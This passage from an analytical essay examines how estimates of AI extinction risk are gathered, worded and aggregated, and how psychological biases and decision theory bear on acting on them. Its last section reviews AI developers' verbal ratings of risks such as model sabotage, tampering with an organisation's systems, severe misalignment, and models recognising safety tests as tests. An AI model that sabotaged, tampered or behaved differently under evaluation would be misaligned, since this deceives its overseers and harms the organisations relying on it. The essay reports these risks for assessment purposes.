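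A third option is the geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product of the five estimates. It gives equal weight to a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease, and is 0.1% for the original five. But an answer of one in a trillion would reduce it to about 0.004%, and a single answer of zero, which some of the superforecasters gave, would reduce it to zero.

The median best describes typical opinion, but the mean is the right probability for someone who thinks each of the five estimates is equally likely to be right. If one of them is 10%, the mean is at least 2%, however low the other four are. Anyone can raise the mean by giving a very high number, so estimates should get equal weight only if the people who gave them have equally good reasons.

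The choice between the mean and the median makes a large difference. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years was about 14%, nearly three times the median. In the tournament's accuracy check, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good argument for combining forecasts in some way. But the check covered only 38 questions, too few to show whether the median is better than the mean for probabilities far below 1%.

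Averages are not much use when opinion splits into two camps. If all 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had answered 0.12% and all 11 concerned participants had answered 20%, the mean would be about 10%, an estimate nobody gave. The median would depend on recruitment, because adding one sceptic would make it 0.12% and adding one concerned participant would make it 20%.

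## How wording and severity change people's estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 members of the public, all college graduates, for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed participants the probabilities of some rare events and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

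AI's share of the total risk hardly changed. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may be better at comparing risks than at estimating the probability of any one of them.

The lower answers are not obviously better. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. The follow-up's median for extinction from all causes combined, including war, disease and AI, is one-fifteenth of that.

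### Scale, examples and number sense

The researchers changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall each change caused. On a percentage scale, a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1 or 2, the smallest whole numbers above zero, without meaning anything precise. On the "1 in X" scale, adding three zeros to X makes the stated risk a thousand times smaller.

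Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, although the two are equal. A mildly worried participant might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering as "1 in X". People also sometimes take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. A worried participant who made that mistake would have typed a large X and so recorded a tiny risk.

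The examples ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), with a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) in between. These numbers could have acted as anchors, pulling participants' estimates towards them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the research, says that his team ran a further test without the lowest examples, and several participants chose the lowest one left. The examples must have shaped those answers, since the scale had not changed. Karger thinks these participants may have had a poor sense of small probabilities, or may just have been trying to tell the researchers that the risk was very low, rather than giving a real probability.

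Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. This was only one person, and extinction has no known figure to check estimates against.

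Most people do seem to need examples to judge very small probabilities. In 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told participants the probability that an accident at a chemical plant would kill someone living nearby. One group was told 1 in 100,000, another 1 in 1 million and a third 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally risky, although the highest probability was 100 times the lowest. The researchers concluded that people need fairly detailed comparisons with other risks before they can judge differences between such small numbers. Participants who answered 2% without seeing examples may therefore have done so partly because they had no feeling for much smaller probabilities.

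People who forecast regularly do better. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who helped to analyse a large set of geopolitical forecasts, as saying that forecasters gained the most from precise numbers when the probabilities were very small. But the example he gives of an important difference is 5% versus 2%. Forecasters who can tell those apart may not be able to tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

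A cleaner experiment would use four groups, testing each scale with and without examples. It would also need to include experts. When 80,000 Hours published the interview in September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, and the institute doesn't appear to have published such a test since. The effect on both groups is probably smaller than on the public, because experts on AI risk often had firm views before anyone surveyed them and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter, though. The public's median fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, and a fall of two orders of magnitude would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.03%.

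### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts gave AI researchers different versions of some questions. Because the versions were assigned at random, a clear difference in the answers is good evidence that the wording mattered. The table shows the answers to three versions of the question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

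| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| That future AI advances will cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| That future AI advances will cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| That people's inability to control advanced AI will cause it | 10% | 19.4% |

An inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

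The medians exaggerate this effect. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from one to the other. Across several questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, and a median of 5% becomes 10% once that share passes one half. The means don't jump this way, and they differ by only about three percentage points between the first and third versions.

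The same caution applies to changes over time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results of a further AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer to the first version had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions combined, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance, again just over half. Researchers had probably become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. Only 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

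Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. In the 2024 survey they were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098.

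Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers gave later dates when the question was about occupations. Those researchers had first considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have had physical work in mind, or imagined employers actually replacing people, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

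A smaller change to the form of the question also changed the estimates. AI Impacts gave half the researchers fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and did the reverse with the other half. Answers to the first version gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. Answers to the second version put it at 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Anyone who uses a date from these surveys to argue that AI is an urgent or a distant danger is relying partly on that weighting.

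Comparing separate surveys is a much weaker way to measure the effect of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the first version of the question in the table. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The adapted question had an added phrase about "unimpeded" progress, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

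### Worse outcomes can seem more probable

The severity of an event can affect how likely people think it is, even though severity and probability are separate. In 2009, Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed participants pictures that displayed the chance of an event directly, so participants did not have to guess it from experience. Some participants read that the event would be extremely bad, and others that it would be fairly neutral. Both groups saw the same chance, but those who read about the worse outcome gave higher estimates.

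The effect appeared when people could do something about the event, so Harris and colleagues explain it by the consequences of being wrong. If a low estimate might lead people to ignore a disaster they could have prevented, it is safer to err on the high side.

A little decision theory shows how much this could matter. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation costs $u$ and each point of overestimation costs $o$. The answer with the lowest expected cost is the one that the person thinks has a probability of

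$$\frac{u}{u+o}$$

of being at least as high as the truth. If the two errors are equally costly, that is the middle of the person's range. If underestimating is nine times as costly, it is a value that the person is 90% sure the truth does not exceed. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 20% would answer 15% in the first case and 19% in the second.

Extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, and many people who warn about it believe that governments and companies could prevent it. These are the conditions for the effect, so it probably raises some estimates of AI risk. It is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.1% and 20%, unless people's ranges are also very wide. If an estimate already includes a safety margin, a government that multiplies it by the number of lives at stake counts the severity twice.

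Severity also affects what probability people take a word to mean. In 2011, Harris and Corner gave participants statements about environmental risks that expressed probability in words. They varied the severity of the consequences but kept the event the same, because worse events are often rarer and readers might take that into account. On average, participants took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the consequences were severe.

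Schneider and colleagues point out that "unlikely" means anything from 0 to 33% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that readers understand such terms better when the number appears beside the word every time. An AI developer that calls a catastrophic risk "low" without giving a number may therefore alarm some readers more than it intended and give others too much reassurance.

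### Paying attention to the outcome and not the odds

People can also know a probability and largely ignore it. In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" and argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had shown this the year before. They asked people to imagine facing either a $20 loss or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to name the most they would pay to avoid it. The table gives the median answers.

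| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 99-fold increase in the probability raised the payment 18-fold for the money, but by less than half for the shock. The researchers had told participants the odds, so their beliefs about the probability can't explain the difference.

Sunstein ran a similar test with law students, who said how much they would pay to remove a risk of cancer from drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median payment rose from $25 for a risk of 1 in 1 million to $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. When he described a gruesome death, the median was $100 for both risks.

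Probability neglect can make people overreact to a small risk or underreact to a large one. The participants who faced a nearly certain shock offered only $3 more than those who faced a very unlikely one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, people who react to it much as they would to a chance of 1 in 1,000 are probably not worried enough.

### Vivid cases and long lists

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that Amos Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues later asked Americans how common various causes of death were. Participants thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. News outlets cover tornadoes but rarely report asthma deaths.

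How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the description, those who also imagined the disease thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely if the symptoms were vague.

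Availability could therefore distort estimates of AI risk in either direction. Films about hostile machines and news of AI agents breaking into a company make a disaster easy to picture. But nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, and some of the proposed routes to one are hard to picture. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could foresee how a far more capable system would defeat humans, availability would lead people to underestimate the danger.

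Breaking a category into parts can raise its estimated probability too. In a study published in 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely a randomly chosen person was to die from various causes. Students who considered natural causes as a whole gave them a 58% chance. Others gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and all other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%. Splitting up unnatural causes raised their total from 32% to 53%. Mentioning a cause reminds people of it and makes it seem more important.

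A single vivid cause can seem more important than the whole category it belongs to. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people offered an average of $14.12 for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism, but $12.03 for insurance that covered death from any cause. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey whose median estimate was higher for loss of control than for AI advances in general may have made a similar mistake.

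Lists can lower an estimate as well, because people forget what isn't on them. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, participants put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Similarly, a report that examines three ways AI might kill everyone could leave its readers too confident that there are no others.

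Asking about intermediate death tolls may also lower estimates of extinction. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) invited suggestions for the institute's next tournament. One reader suspected that forecasters had been counting disasters that kill 99% to 99.99% of people as extinction, though these would leave between 80 million and 800,000 alive. He proposed asking about several death tolls between 10% of humanity and nearly everyone. He expected forecasters to lower their estimates once they had to consider how a disaster could keep killing until fewer than 5,000 people remained.

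### Decision weights

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, a description of how people choose between risks, explains why someone might pay more to avoid a rare loss than its probability seems to justify. In the version they published in 1992, people act as if a loss with probability $p$ had the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

They estimated $\delta$ at 0.69 for losses. If $\delta$ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For a probability of 1%, $p^{\delta}$ is about 0.042 and the denominator is about 1.05, so the weight is about 4%.

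| Probability of the loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

If we ignore the theory's other adjustments, a person with these weights would pay $40 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the average loss is only $10. The same person would pay too little to avoid an almost certain loss.

A decision weight describes how much a probability affects someone's choice, not how likely they think the event is. The person who pays $40 may know that the chance is 1%. Prospect theory is therefore no reason to think that an expert who gives a 4% chance of extinction really believes it is 1%. A forecaster could overestimate a risk because of a vivid story, and a minister could then give that estimate too much weight, but these would be two separate errors.

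The formula is also unreliable for tiny probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky fitted it to choices with probabilities between 1% and 99%. Extending it to 1 in 30 million gives a weight of about 1 in 140,000, more than 200 times the probability, but nothing in their data supports that figure. In 1979 they had written that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe much the same pattern. People treat tiny probabilities as zero in most situations, but as much bigger than they are when somebody asks about them, as happens in any survey about extinction.

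### Risks that people learn from experience

In the experiments behind prospect theory, people chose after reading the odds. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared choices made this way with choices made from experience. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 units and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some participants read the odds. Others had two buttons on a screen, one for each option, and could press them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before making one choice that counted.

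Among people who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss to avoid the bigger one, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing the buttons. The first group acted as if the rare loss were more likely than it was, and the second acted as if it were less likely.

Much of the difference came from small samples. Participants typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. A loss that happens 10% of the time has about a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses, so nearly half the participants might never have seen the risky button produce a loss.

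Everyday experience of AI is a similar sample. If AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten years would pass without one 99% of the time, and people who had used it daily might feel that they had tested it thoroughly. People who mainly read about AI risk are closer to the participants who saw the odds in writing. The two groups may therefore disagree about the risk even when they know the same facts. The comparison is imperfect because readers of an argument about AI get only somebody's estimate, while Hertwig's participants had a true probability to discover.

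### Using bias to dismiss an estimate

Either side can use these effects to explain why the other is wrong. A sceptic can say that worried experts imagine vivid disasters, list many routes to them and add a safety margin to their estimates because the stakes are high. A worried expert can reply that sceptics rely on years of harmless experience, can't picture something that has never happened and overlook whatever is missing from their lists. Each side could make its argument whether the true risk was 20% or one in a million, so neither argument is evidence about the risk.

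Another reader of the institute's post argued that people who believe in a risk of 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, because they seldom think about anything so improbable, and that people less often give a number that is too low. That is plausible for answers given as percentages. But in the "1 in X" survey, the public's median for extinction from all causes was well below Ord's estimate for asteroids alone, so answers that are too low may also be common when the question encourages them.

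To correct an estimate for bias, researchers would need to know the direction and size of the bias for that kind of question and forecaster. They could measure this on rare events whose frequency they know. Karger said in 2024 that his colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment of this sort, and that some ways of asking seemed to give more accurate answers, though only a few hundred people had taken part so far. The institute also planned to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can calculate the true probability. Until such tests include the people whose estimates of AI risk get quoted, possible bias is a reason for wider uncertainty around both high and low estimates, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

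## Acting on a small chance of a very large loss

One way to compare risks is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If human extinction killed all 8.2 billion people alive, the AI experts' estimate of 3% would mean 246 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean 31 million. Members of the public gave a probability of 1 in 30 million on the "1 in X" scale, which would mean 273 expected deaths. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which a government can remove a tenth of the risk at a cost of $10 billion.

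| Probability | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 246 million | 24.6 million | $400 |
| 0.38% | 31 million | 3.1 million | $3,200 |
| 1 in 30 million | 273 | 27 | $370 million |

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth the cost. By that standard, the programme breaks even if the risk is about one in a million. It is well worth its cost at either 3% or 0.38%, so the disagreement between the experts and superforecasters, which four months of argument did not resolve, does not affect this decision. The change to the public's survey reverses it, because the programme is not worth its cost at 1 in 30 million.

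The assumption that the programme removes a tenth of the risk matters as much as the probability. If the probability is 0.38%, the programme would still be worth $10 billion if it removed only one part in 40,000 of the risk, but nobody knows how to show that an AI policy achieves even that. Some policies might increase the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

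Judged by deaths alone, extinction is only 1.25 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference was far greater because extinction would also end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the second and third found extinction uniquely bad. Some other groups were asked about zebras instead of humans, or sterilisation instead of death. Others were reminded of the long-term consequences or asked to consider a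 future without war or sadness for any survivors.

| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even when asked the basic question, though only 28 of them answered it.

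Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think about the victims and overlook the long term, and that they might change their minds on reflection. The study's reminder about the long term came close to stating Parfit's argument, so some participants may have given the answer they thought was wanted. A person can also reflect carefully and decide that never being born harms nobody. In a separate American sample, people were on average close to neutral about whether a new happy person makes the world better.

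The expected loss is much larger if future people are counted. Bostrom has estimated that humanity's future could contain at least $10^{16}$ lives. Even a 1 in 30 million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 333 million lives, which is more than the 3% estimate gives when only living people are counted. If future people are included, the $10 billion programme would pass at all three probabilities.

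However, a large future requires humanity to survive later dangers too. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose every century has the same extinction risk $r$. Surviving the present century then gives humanity an average of $1/r$ centuries, including this one. A programme that removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by $fr$, so the expected gain in centuries is

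$$fr \times \frac{1}{r} = f$$

Removing a tenth of the risk gains humanity ten years, whether $r$ is 20% or 0.1%. That is worth a great deal, but far less than $10^{16}$ lives. The gain is much larger if later centuries will be far safer, so people who rely on the long future to justify spending on AI safety also need a reason to expect that safety.

### Dividing a budget among several risks

Humanity has to survive every existential risk it faces, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget in this situation. Let $s_i$ be the chance of surviving risk $i$ with no spending, $a_i$ the amount by which each dollar raises that chance (its "addressability"), and $v_i$ the number of dollars spent. The overall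 chance of survival is

$$S = \prod_i (s_i + a_i v_i)$$

Spending one more dollar on risk $i$ raises $S$ by the proportion $a_i/(s_i + a_i v_i)$. The money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability. Spending on that risk raises its ratio, and once the ratio equals the next lowest, the two risks should share the money.

Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, and can raise either the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. The first option gives a better chance of surviving both, 3.6% (9% of 40%) compared with 3.2% (4% of 80%), even though the second looks much better.

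Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three such risks. Participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but took too little account of the chance of survival. In a simple model of their choices, how easily money could reduce a risk had about 80% of the weight that the best choices required, and the chance of survival had about 27%.

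Rewording the problem in terms of survival did not help, and neither did telling people how many times greater the chance of surviving each risk would be if it got the whole budget. In the version with these ratios, 59% of people failed a check on their understanding, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk.

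For most of the published estimates about AI, neglecting the chance of survival would matter little. The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%, but a 3% or 0.38% risk of extinction means a 97% or 99.6% chance of survival. When all the survival chances are that high, the ratio depends almost entirely on addressability. The error would matter more to someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that disaster is likely. Spreading the money evenly may also be less of a mistake in practice, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth.

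### Pascal's mugging

Judging by expected loss can also lead to absurd decisions. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who tells Pascal that he has magical powers and will repay him for his wallet with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average. The contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could still have made the offer worth taking by promising more days.

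Yudkowsky had named the problem "Pascal's mugging" two years earlier. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the future of humanity instead of claiming magic powers. Almost any act, including buying the pint, has some minute chance of affecting whether humanity survives. With enough future lives at stake, that chance could seem to justify anything.

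In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The philosopher Petra Kosonen lists three proposed cut-offs in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself, which is just high enough to justify refusing in Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. Monton thinks other people may reasonably choose a different cut-off.

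Ignoring every probability below a cut-off creates its own problems. Kosonen points out that a pandemic might have a high chance of destroying humanity this century but only a tiny chance of doing so between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055. Someone who ignored the tiny risk in each hour would ignore the whole danger. A simple cut-off also makes a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a prize worth no more than a blank piece of paper.

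There is also an argument for letting tiny probabilities count. In a case devised by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and described in Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the devil visits someone with one year to live. He offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. Then he offers a hundred years at a chance 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade seems sensible, but after 50,000 of them the chance of survival is less than 1 in $10^{21}$. Anyone who would refuse the final gamble has to say which trade was the first mistake, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

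Another response is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, so that the mugger can't keep raising his offer. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep ordinary decision theory and propose a "many muggers" reply. Pascal thinks of the mugger's reward because the mugger mentioned it, but Pascal might have just as good a chance of an equally vast reward if he keeps his wallet. Kosonen considers the debate unresolved.

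### Are the estimates for AI that small?

The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are above all three cut-offs. The public's 1 in 30 million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's but tens of millions of times higher than Monton's. Someone can therefore reject Pascal's deal and still take most published estimates of AI risk seriously.

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off can depend on the period over which it is measured, as in Kosonen's pandemic example. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below Buffon's cut-off. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about seat belts. The chance of dying on one drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a driver can sensibly adopt a rule of always wearing a belt. A government deciding on a lasting policy for AI should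 likewise consider the risk over the whole period the policy affects.

A more serious objection is that each person can make very little difference. If a programme removes a tenth of a 0.38% risk, it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2,600. If 10,000 people contribute equally to the programme, each one lowers it by about 1 in 26 million. Under Buffon's rule, each of them would ignore so small a chance and not contribute. In reply, Kosonen describes an asteroid that many defence systems could try to hit, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignored that chance, the asteroid would strike, even though together they would probably have stopped it. Governments and large companies make decisions for many people at once, so they have less reason than an individual to ignore the effect of their choices.

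Pascal's mugging is a better analogy for arguments that combine a tiny probability with trillions of future lives. The $10 billion programme can be justified without counting future lives if the probability is 3%, but the case for it depends entirely on them if the probability is 1 in 30 million. A small error in the reasoning could then matter more than the risk itself.

### Numerical limits in other industries

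Regulators of other dangerous technologies often state how much risk they will accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as too much for an industry to impose on a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the industry must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If this standard applied to AI, the experts' 3% by 2100, or about 1 in 2,600 a year, would be too high. The superforecasters' 0.38% would fall in the middle range. But these limits are for risks to individuals, and regulators are usually stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once.

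The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Such a figure can be checked against past accidents. Those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the US benchmark.

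Regulators require that any failure that would cause a catastrophe on a large passenger aircraft have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures gives one in a billion for each. Engineers can't fly a plane for a billion hours to check, but they can test its parts and calculate how often several would fail together.

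Some people want similar limits for AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that an acceptable risk of extinction might be 1 in 100 million a year. The superforecasters' median estimate is about 5,000 times higher. The physicist Max Tegmark has called on companies to calculate, before building a highly advanced system, the probability that they will lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly approved the first nuclear test after estimating a chance of less than 1 in 3 million that it would ignite the atmosphere.

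Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend a more cautious approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They think a limit on risk is better justified in principle than a limit on capability, but harder to check. They therefore suggest that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. This seems the better way to use a risk limit for now, because a company that had to prove a risk below 1 in 100 million could choose among estimates that differ by far more than that.

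### Developers' verbal ratings

AI companies mostly describe the risk in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". That rating rules out zero risk but sets no upper limit that later events could prove wrong.

A verbal category can also stay the same while the risk increases. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, the rating for Claude Opus 5 was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Claude Opus 5*. In these statements, Anthropic ranks its models by risk but does not say how large the differences are.

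SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers hazards such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic thereby acknowledged that the incidents were evidence of greater risk, but readers can't tell from the labels whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

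Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, describes severe misalignment that is unknown and present throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 0.4% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it. If "very unlikely" means 10% instead, the chance is 4%. Neither figure is Anthropic's. A catastrophe would also require the model to attempt serious harm and be capable of it.

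The report also calls the expected harm from some kinds of misalignment "low", which is a much stronger claim than calling the probability low. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction means 820,000 expected deaths. Anyone who calls the expected harm low has to believe that the worst outcomes are extremely improbable.

The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the model's "very low" risk rating relied on tests that may not measure what they are meant to, and that the model may have recognised as tests. It does not claim that the model was unsafe.

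METR, an outside organization, reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says the review questions the method but affirms that the risk is low. METR's agreement makes the rating more credible, though METR could not check evidence that Anthropic had left out.

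A rating also matters less if a change in it doesn't require any action. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the company's current safety policy as a plan the company can change at any time. On that reading, raising the rating from "very low" to "low" doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or delay anything.

OpenAI used different wording in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. The statement was only about the model's capability, and it was compatible with any chance from 1% to 99% that Astra had reached that level. But OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and less than four weeks later it confirmed that the model was Critical. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "low", but it can lead to stricter safeguards if a company has to treat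 a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise.
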